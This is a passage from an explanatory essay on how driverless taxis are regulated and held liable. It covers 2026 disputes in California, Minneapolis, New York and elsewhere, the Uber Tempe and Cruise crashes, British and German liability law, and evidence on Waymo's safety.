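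The state has tightened its own rules in the meantime. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted the most significant update to its autonomous vehicle rules since 2018, when it first permitted driverless testing and deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules added oversight and enforcement but also opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks. A separate state law, passed in 2024, requires companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to, which is close to what San Francisco's firefighters had wanted.

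Other states divide power differently. Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017. In the spring of 2026, Minnesota legislators from both parties agreed that the state needed a statewide law but could not agree on safety and jobs. MPR News reported that this left cities to deal with the cars themselves, without knowing whether they had the authority.

The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets equipment standards and oversees recalls, including software-only recalls. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles through the agency because they might drive into closed freeway work zones, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Federal law also limits each maker to selling 2,500 cars a year that do not meet the ordinary standards, such as cars without a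 steering wheel.

The main proposal on driverless cars in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio. As proposed early in the year, it would raise that limit to 90,000, require makers to present evidence that their systems are safe, and stop states from setting their own performance standards for automated driving. Congress has also been working on a much larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would be a natural place to add rules on driverless cars. NACo (2026), the association of American county governments, describes it as a bipartisan proposal to spend $580 billion on transport over five years. At the end of June, NACo was still urging the House to vote on transport legislation.

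A federal ban on state performance standards would go further than the uniform traffic code of 1926. Hoover's conference wrote that code as a model each legislature could adopt, change or ignore, so states kept their power even when their cities lost theirs. Under Latta's bill, a company might argue that a state rule on how a robotaxi behaves near roadworks is a performance standard, and so void. The state could answer that it was only enforcing its traffic laws. The outcome would matter because a state rule of that kind caused the most serious restriction on Waymo in 2026.

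### New York keeps its ban

New York's existing law keeps robotaxis out by requiring a human driver. A company that wants to carry passengers without one must first persuade the legislature to change the law.

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul made a budget proposal to legalise commercial robotaxi pilots in the state, but she withdrew it about a month later after an outcry. Popa writes that Waymo's exclusion from New York City is political, not technical, and attributes it to opposition from Mayor Zohran Mamdani, labour unions and the taxi lobby. Mamdani had been an ally of the taxi drivers for years, and joined their hunger strike over medallion debt in 2021, when he was a state legislator.

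But Hochul's proposal did not cover New York City, so Waymo could not have opened a driverless taxi service there even if the proposal had passed. The city's drivers presumably saw pilot programs in Buffalo or Rochester as a first step towards Manhattan. They were probably right, since a few years of uneventful service elsewhere in the state would have been Waymo's best argument for entering the city.

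Popa's headline attributes the exclusion to the taxi lobby. The lobby's influence is hard to separate from that of the unions and the mayor, because all three wanted the same thing. No documented crash in New York decided the matter, since Waymo had no driverless passenger service there. Lobbying was enough because existing law favoured the drivers. In the 1920s, by contrast, the law favoured the car makers, because cars were already legal and people who wanted to slow them down had to get new rules passed.

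### Minneapolis tries to put a person in the car

Minneapolis's council attempted the harder task of restricting robotaxis where no state law clearly banned them. Waymo had been testing cars in the city with people behind the wheel since the previous winter but had not begun taking passengers.

On 1 October 2026 the council approved an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The monitor would have to hold a driving licence and earn at least the minimum wage. The rules would not take effect until October 2027. Supporters said the delay would give the city time to study the subject.

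The ordinance called these people safety monitors, but its supporters talked mainly about jobs. Robin Wonsley, a council member, said that automation had "a demonstrated track record of leading to job displacement". Supporters warned that thousands of ride-hailing drivers could lose their jobs. A robotaxi service would displace fewer drivers than that in its first months, but the figures from California suggest that a large one could eventually displace that many.

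A required monitor would remove most of the financial reason for a driverless taxi. If a monitor earned $16 an hour and the car completed two trips an hour, the monitor's wages alone would add $8 to the cost of each trip, on top of the cost of a car full of expensive sensors. San Francisco's rule that somebody must stay within thirty feet of a delivery robot has the same effect. Existing drivers would keep their jobs if Waymo stayed away, but if it came anyway, some of them might end up working as monitors for the minimum wage.

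A monitor might prevent some accidents, but someone who has watched a car drive itself correctly for hours may not react quickly when it makes a mistake. The safety case for the rule is therefore weaker than the employment case. The rule's supporters would have had a more straightforward argument for a limit on the number of robotaxis, though a court might have found that easier to strike down.

Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance and defended the veto in a television interview a day after the council's vote (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His spokesperson had called the measure "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to pre-empt the city. Frey wanted the state to write the rules.

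The first half of that criticism is fair, since the ordinance would probably have kept Waymo out. The second half is a prediction, and Minnesota's legislators had just failed to agree on any law, so they might not have agreed on one to overrule Minneapolis. But a company facing a ban in the state's largest city would have had a much stronger reason to press them for one.

On 15 October the drivers' campaign won a majority of the council but not the two-thirds needed to override the veto. Seven members voted to override, two short of the nine required, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported that five voted against. Wonsley said supporters would try again. That same week, St Paul's council was more cautious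 and asked its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and protections for workers.

### San Diego and Massachusetts

San Diego's council had less power. In mid-September 2026, about a month after the utilities commission approved Waymo's expanded service, the council called for more safeguards on robotaxis. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) links the vote to recent reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. The council's resolution asked for local control over the vehicles (*City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026).

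A council resolution asking for local control does not change state law, and Waymo's state permits stayed in force. But it can help a sympathetic legislator show that a large city wants the law changed. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

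The freeway ban can support either side of that argument. It shows that the state will restrict a company when it finds a danger, which weakens the claim that only a city will protect its streets. But the department acted on freeways, where the cars endangered road crews and fast traffic. A car that blocks a fire engine or a trolley is a local problem that city officials are likely to hear about first.

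In Massachusetts, the campaign has come mainly from labour. Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in October 2026, and several groups testified to a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). Ride-hailing drivers there are unusually well placed to organise because voters gave them the right to form unions in November 2024. Having only just won the right to bargain over pay, these unions have an obvious reason to oppose driverless cars. The campaign has not yet produced a decision, so it is too early to judge its effect.

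### California closes the freeways

The most restrictive decision of the autumn came from California's DMV, not from any of these campaigns. On 11 November 2026 the agency barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The order covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

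In April and May, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. After further incidents on 18 May, the company stopped freeway rides nationwide, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrections. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. The company updated its software and began bringing freeway rides back in late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, weaving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A widely shared video showed a patrol car swerving in front of the robotaxi.

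Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the department, said driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He stressed that cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, including after the earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the cars hit nothing, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

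Groveman's argument is stronger. No one was injured, but a regulator does not have to wait for a car to hit a road worker, and three cars making the same mistake in one place suggests a fault that the whole fleet shares. When software misreads a closure, every car that takes that road may make the same mistake, whereas a single human driver who misreads it endangers only one site.

Public pressure may have played some part. The video was embarrassing, and Groveman listed the traffic break among the reasons for the order. But the department had been following the work-zone problem for almost six months, and a correction had failed. The department also acted within six days of the Burlingame incident and did not make the order public until 17 November, which does not look like a response to a campaign.

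Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars still carried passengers on ordinary streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it was still in force on 19 November. The department has given no date for a decision, and as of 5 December there were no reports that it had lifted the ban.

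The DMV restricted an entire fleet by changing the terms of a company's permits. No official could have done this to the cars of the 1920s, because each had its own owner and driver.

| Place | Who could decide | Result by early December 2026 | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | State legislature and governor | Driverless taxis remain illegal | Lobbying by taxi interests and unions, helped by existing law |
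| Minneapolis | City council and mayor, though their authority is uncertain | Ordinance vetoed; override failed | Drivers' campaign won a majority; the mayor's veto stopped it |
| San Diego | State agencies | Council resolution with no direct effect on permits | Reports of blocked emergency crews, and a wish for local control |
| Massachusetts | Not yet settled | Rally and testimony; no decision | Union campaign |
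| California freeways | State DMV | Driverless cars barred | Repeated, documented entry into work zones |

Organised drivers did best where they were defending an existing rule, as in New York, where they needed the legislature to do nothing. In Minneapolis they needed a new rule, and a majority was not enough to secure it. Regulators in California responded to a record of failures, but they restricted only the kind of driving where the failures had occurred. A safety finding is thus quick and hard for a company to dispute, but it gives drivers little lasting protection, because the company can regain its permission by fixing the fault.

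### Wuhan's taxi drivers

Drivers elsewhere have raised the same objection, with less chance of getting a vote on it. By the summer of 2024, the Chinese technology company Baidu had several hundred Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan. Their discounted fares were about 4 to 16 yuan for a trip that cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver. A local taxi company asked the transport authorities to limit the service, saying the robotaxis were taking away its drivers' income.

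That July an Apollo Go car struck a pedestrian, apparently lightly. Baidu said the person was crossing against the light, and many people on Chinese social media sided with the car. American motor clubs had to campaign to persuade people to blame pedestrians who crossed improperly, but that view was already common in Wuhan when the driverless car arrived.

The authorities did not impose the limit, and Baidu continued to expand. This does not show that Wuhan's residents welcomed the cars, because Chinese drivers cannot form independent unions, officials can remove critical posts, and the national and city governments both wanted the industry to succeed. The Wuhan drivers' complaint closely resembled the one in Minneapolis, but they had no elected council to take it to.

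### What people tell pollsters

National polls have found more suspicion of driverless cars than enthusiasm. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults whether the widespread use of driverless passenger vehicles would be a good or bad idea for society. Forty-four per cent said bad, 26 per cent said good, and most of the rest were unsure. Sixty-three per cent said they would not want to ride in one. Very few respondents could have ridden in one, since hardly any city then had a public driverless service.

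In an American Automobile Association survey in early 2025, 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent the year before, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to. The survey covered only drivers, so it left out many of the people who might benefit most from a robotaxi.

In San Francisco, by contrast, the local political group GrowSF found that voter support for robotaxis rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025. GrowSF is generally friendly to the technology industry, which is a reason for some caution about the level of support, but less of a reason to doubt the increase, because the same group measured both figures.

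The gap between 67 per cent in San Francisco and 13 per cent nationally exaggerates the difference in opinion, because the polls asked different questions. GrowSF asked voters whether they supported robotaxis, while the American Automobile Association asked drivers whether they would trust one enough to ride in it. A person can be afraid to ride and still think others should be allowed to. San Franciscans may also have been more open to new technology from the start, although fewer than half supported robotaxis in 2023.

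The change within San Francisco is more informative. Over those two years, Cruise left the city, Waymo's service grew, and many residents took a ride or got used to seeing the cars. Any of these could have raised support, and the polls cannot separate their effects. Protest also continued. After a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat, in October 2025, residents mourned it publicly, and a city supervisor called for voters in each county to have a say over driverless cars.

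Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that people expect them to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If he is right, a robotaxi that drives into a work zone may hurt its maker's reputation more than a person making the same mistake would hurt the reputation of other motorists. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits, including the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck.

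Support for robotaxis grew in San Francisco even though passengers don't own the cars, so regular use, or simply familiarity, may build some of the support that car ownership built in the 1920s. But passengers have less reason than owners to fight for the cars, because a ban would take away only one of their ways of getting home. Drivers have more at stake than passengers, since they may lose their jobs if the city allows robotaxis.

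## Who answers when a driverless car causes harm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in the middle of a block, where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, was in the driver's seat.

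The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

### How the software treated a woman in the road

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, or labelled it "other". It then predicted the object's path from both its past positions and how things of that class usually move. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

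| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as newly detected while she walked across the road.

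At 3.9 seconds before the crash, the car was 243 feet from the point of impact and travelling at almost 45 miles an hour. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed roughly 140 feet to stop. When it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before the crash, it could no longer stop in time within those limits. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

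The NTSB found that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, and that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But investigators also wrote that although the software assigned no explicit goal to people away from crosswalks, it could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement. Uber's engineers had therefore built in an assumption about where people cross, not an instruction to ignore jaywalkers, and that assumption became much more dangerous when the software lost Herzberg's earlier positions.

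Uber's own staff knew to expect jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and several operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. The software also stopped discarding the earlier positions of objects it was tracking. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

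Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its brakes would have prevented the collision in seventeen. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than ten miles an hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the brakes would probably have performed somewhat worse in practice.

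### Who took the blame in Tempe

Arizona law requires anyone crossing outside a crosswalk to yield to "all vehicles on the roadway", which is close to the rule in the 1926 model code. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians, in or out of a crosswalk. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor, and thought methamphetamine in her blood might have impaired her judgement. But it also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down.

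Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the video of its operators, although it had caught eighteen of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

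Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges and soon settled over Herzberg's death, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which added "sic" after "jaywalking" when quoting the NTSB, apparently to object to the term.

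Because the case settled, no court had to decide how much the pedestrian's mid-block crossing would have reduced the damages. The old category of the jaywalker still affected the case, first through the software's assumptions and then through the official list of causes. The operator was prosecuted despite the jaywalking, and she bore more of the legal blame than the company that had designed the test.

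In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Vasquez fits the idea only in part, because she could have looked up. But Uber had given her alone the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked, and then hardly checked whether she was doing it.

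### What Cruise left out

The next major case involved a car with no operator inside. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly recorded a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. Cruise said the robotaxi could not have avoided hitting her, which may be true, but that does not excuse the dragging.

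The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that included it, but technical problems prevented that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the accident. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives these details.

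State regulators had similar complaints. California's DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging began, according to the California State Assembly. InsideEVs reported that the state's utilities commission said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and given it no footage. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found "a fundamental misapprehension" in Cruise's dealings with regulators, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The firm could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff had seen on the evening of the crash, according to Fortune (2024).

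Cruise incurred about $2.1 million in penalties for failing to send regulators a complete account. The utilities commission settled for $112,500 and NHTSA for $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted to a federal criminal charge of filing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred that case for three years and can revive it if the company breaks the agreement. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million.

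Regulators imposed all three penalties on Cruise for what it told them, not because its car dragged a pedestrian. Police could not have ticketed the car. Losing the permit damaged Cruise far more than the fines did. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service about a year later.

### Giving a ticket to an empty car

Until July 2026, Californian police had no established way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, because such tickets go to the driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Parking fines, however, go to the vehicle's owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, costing it $957,008 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*).

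Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. Under the procedure in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and either leaves it where the company stores the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car might injure someone and marked the notice for priority.

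A company that fails to pass on a notice to the DMV can lose its permit. But a notice carries no set fine, and according to the California State Assembly's briefing, it is unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so it may have to rely on the company to report the notice. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

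A fine of ordinary size might not achieve much, although the lack of one looks like a serious weakness. San Francisco's parking fines averaged about $115, and they evidently did not stop Waymo's cars from parking illegally. Waymo's tickets rose from about eleven a day in 2025 to about twenty-one a day in the first half of 2026, but its fleet was growing too, so each car may not have parked illegally more often.

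The DMV's power over permits gives a company a much stronger reason to obey. Before 2026 the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also cut the number of cars or limit where, when and in what weather they drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Its November order against Waymo on freeways was one such restriction. The department can also demand information about an incident through a "Preliminary Information Notice" (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026) and can act against a company that does not reply.

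A correction to the software also reaches every car, whereas fining a human driver for ignoring a police officer might improve only that person's driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

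### What a victim must prove in California

A notice of noncompliance does not compensate the victim, so an injured pedestrian in California still has to rely mainly on ordinary injury law to recover hospital costs. The pedestrian can argue that the company was negligent, for example because it put the car on a road the car could not handle. Another option is to argue that the car was a defective product, in which case the manufacturer is liable even if it took reasonable care.

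In a defect claim, the pedestrian still has to show that the car's design or manufacture caused the injury. In some design cases, California courts then require the manufacturer to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. A serious case is likely to need engineers to interpret the car's logs, and their work is expensive. In 1928, by comparison, an injured pedestrian's main difficulty was finding a witness who remembered what the driver had done.

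William Widen and Philip Koopman's *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) proposed a simpler test, in which a court would ask whether a human who drove as the car did would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would pay, and nobody would have to find the faulty line of code. The test is attractive for ordinary mistakes like running a red light but works less well for failures no human would commit. Even so, dragging someone twenty feet would count as careless under almost any test.

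California has largely solved one problem from the 1920s, drivers who could not pay for the harm they caused. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to show that it can pay a judgment for injury, death or damage, using insurance, a bond or its own funds. The statute sets the amount at $5 million. California also reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, so a careless jaywalker no longer loses the whole claim.

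Criminal law is less settled. A company can be convicted of manslaughter in California. The utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts in 2020 over a wildfire. But prosecutors would have to prove criminal negligence, which is harder when hundreds of people worked on the software and no one was driving.

### Britain and Germany

Britain separates paying the victim from punishing the company. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the car caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so any expensive dispute over the software is between two companies that can afford it.

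Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if the government has authorised it and a company has taken responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A robotaxi with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Regulators will be able to fine these companies or withdraw their authorisation, and a company that hides safety information or gives false information can be prosecuted. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured.

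A person sitting at the controls of an authorised car, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. This would protect a later owner who relied on a finished system, but it would not have helped someone in Vasquez's position, because she was testing one that nobody had authorised.

Most of this system is not yet in force. In June 2025 the British government said it would allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

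Since 1909, German law has required a car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, to pay for injuries the car causes, even without proof of carelessness. Germany applies the same rule to driverless cars, and a robotaxi's keeper would normally be the operating company. The keeper is not liable if it proves force majeure, but a software failure would not qualify. When an automated system was driving, the law caps the total payable for deaths and injuries in one accident at €10 million, twice the ordinary cap. A victim who can prove fault may claim more.

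A 2021 law lets driverless cars operate in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. The authorities can fine people who neglect certain duties under the law. A supervisor could be blamed in the way Elish described, but the victim does not have to prove that the supervisor made a mistake to be paid.

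| | California | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company or its insurer, if a court finds it liable or it settles | The car's insurer, which can claim against the manufacturer | The keeper's insurer |
| What the victim must prove | Negligence or a defect, and that it caused the injury | That the car caused the injury while driving itself | That the car's operation caused the injury |
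| Who answers for the driving | The manufacturer, through its permits | The authorised company or licensed operator, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The keeper and the technical supervisor, for their own duties |
| Effect of the victim's own carelessness | Smaller payment | Smaller payment | Smaller payment |

Suppose a robotaxi hits a man crossing mid-block, his losses come to 100,000 in the local currency, and a court puts 30 per cent of the fault on him. If he wins, he receives 70,000 whether the case is in Germany, Britain or California. In Germany and Britain he can start from the fact that the car hit him, but in California he has to explain what the company or the car did wrong.

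### How people divide the blame

When a jury decides a claim, ordinary people's views of blame affect who pays. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. The researchers varied whether each was a human or a machine, and which made a mistake.

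When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Both failed in Tempe, and the only criminal case was against the human, Vasquez. Prosecutors had strong evidence against Vasquez and would have found a case against Uber harder to prove, so their decision does not show that they shared the participants' bias.

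In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for a partly automated car's crash among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants accepted that automation had made it harder for the driver to react, but still blamed the driver most. A minimum-wage safety monitor of the kind Minneapolis's council wanted in every robotaxi could therefore get much of the blame for a crash.

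People hold a car's maker more responsible when nobody is driving. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 5,989 participants. The researchers described accidents in which another vehicle was at fault, and varied whether the innocent car had a human driver or drove itself. Participants held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than either a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car. The researchers concluded that people noticed the self-driving car more, and so thought more about what it could have done to avoid the crash.

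That is close to the first few seconds of the Cruise accident, when a human driver had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path. The result suggests that people would have blamed Cruise somewhat even if the car had stayed where it stopped. However, all three studies used imaginary cases, and participants did not hear lawyers argue or see a victim in court, so the studies are better evidence of people's first reactions than of the verdicts they would reach.

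Together, the experiments suggest that putting a person in the car could protect its manufacturer from blame, even without a campaign like the one motor clubs ran against pedestrians in the 1920s.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares human drivers' crash rates with Waymo's over the 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It uses the crash reports Waymo must send NHTSA, and police records of human crashes in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison covers only ordinary streets, adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drove most, and allows for minor injuries never reported to the police.

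Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is less precise because serious crashes are rare. Waymo has since updated the comparison on its website, reporting about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

Kusano and several of his colleagues work for Waymo, and they chose the human benchmark, which affects the result because human crash rates vary greatly between a quiet suburb and a downtown street at night. But the gap is so wide that only large errors in the adjustments would erase it. Insurance claims also support the result. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of them from Waymo, counted claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for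 property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26.

Claims are an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on whether a victim thinks the other side was at fault and can prove it. But insurers use claims figures to set premiums, so Swiss Re has a reason to get them right.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo had not driven far enough to show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. His argument holds for the 56.7 million miles covered by Kusano's study. At the national rate for 2023, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than one death over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo kills fewer people.

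*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was safer than human drivers. It starts from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. A fleet with that same rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving *n* miles without a death when e^(−0.0000000109*n*) = 0.05, which gives *n* = 275 million. A fleet would therefore have to drive that many miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer, and every death would lengthen the distance.

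Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. Automated-vehicle companies have reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes to NHTSA since 2021, 183 of them minor, according to the California State Assembly. A report does not mean the automated car was at fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. George Graham of the car makers' association made the same objection to newspaper counts in 1924.

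Kusano's team also left freeways out of the comparison. Waymo's best evidence therefore does not cover the kind of road where work-zone failures led to California's freeway order. A low average can hide a dangerous pattern like this, especially if it mainly affects a small group such as road workers.

### Who holds the crash data

In 1924, the car makers' association compiled its own accident statistics, and no regulator could punish it for omissions. Today, robotaxi companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Cruise paid a criminal fine for a report that left out the most serious part of a crash. Anyone can check at least Waymo's crash counts against the published reports.

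California now also requires companies to report their crashes to the state, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. They must also report the miles they drive and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it. Previously, the DMV learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

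The companies still control the most useful evidence. A crash report can show that a robotaxi hit someone, but only the car's video and sensor logs can show whether it should have braked sooner. California requires driverless cars to save sensor data from the thirty seconds before a collision. In Tempe, investigators needed only the last six seconds of data to work out why the car had not stopped, but they had to get it from Uber. An injured pedestrian who wants the same records from a robotaxi company may have to sue for them.

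## Which early rules lasted and which were reversed

The rules people made for early cars are old enough to judge, but it is too early to know which rules for robotaxis and delivery robots will last. Toronto's ban on sidewalk robots, for example, is only about five years old. A rule can reasonably be said to have lasted if it is still in force, or if it stayed in force for at least fifty years after the dispute over it ended. A speed limit counts as lasting even if legislators have changed the number, as long as drivers still have to obey a limit of the same kind.

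| Measure | Date | Main backers | What happened to it | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ban, Graubünden | 1900–1925 | Cantonal government, then voters | Voters lifted it | No |
| Car ban, Prince Edward Island | 1908–1919 | Farmers and a unanimous legislature | Relaxed from 1913, then repealed | No |
| City limits of about 8–10 mph, United States | About 1900 to the 1920s | State legislators and city councils | States raised them | No |
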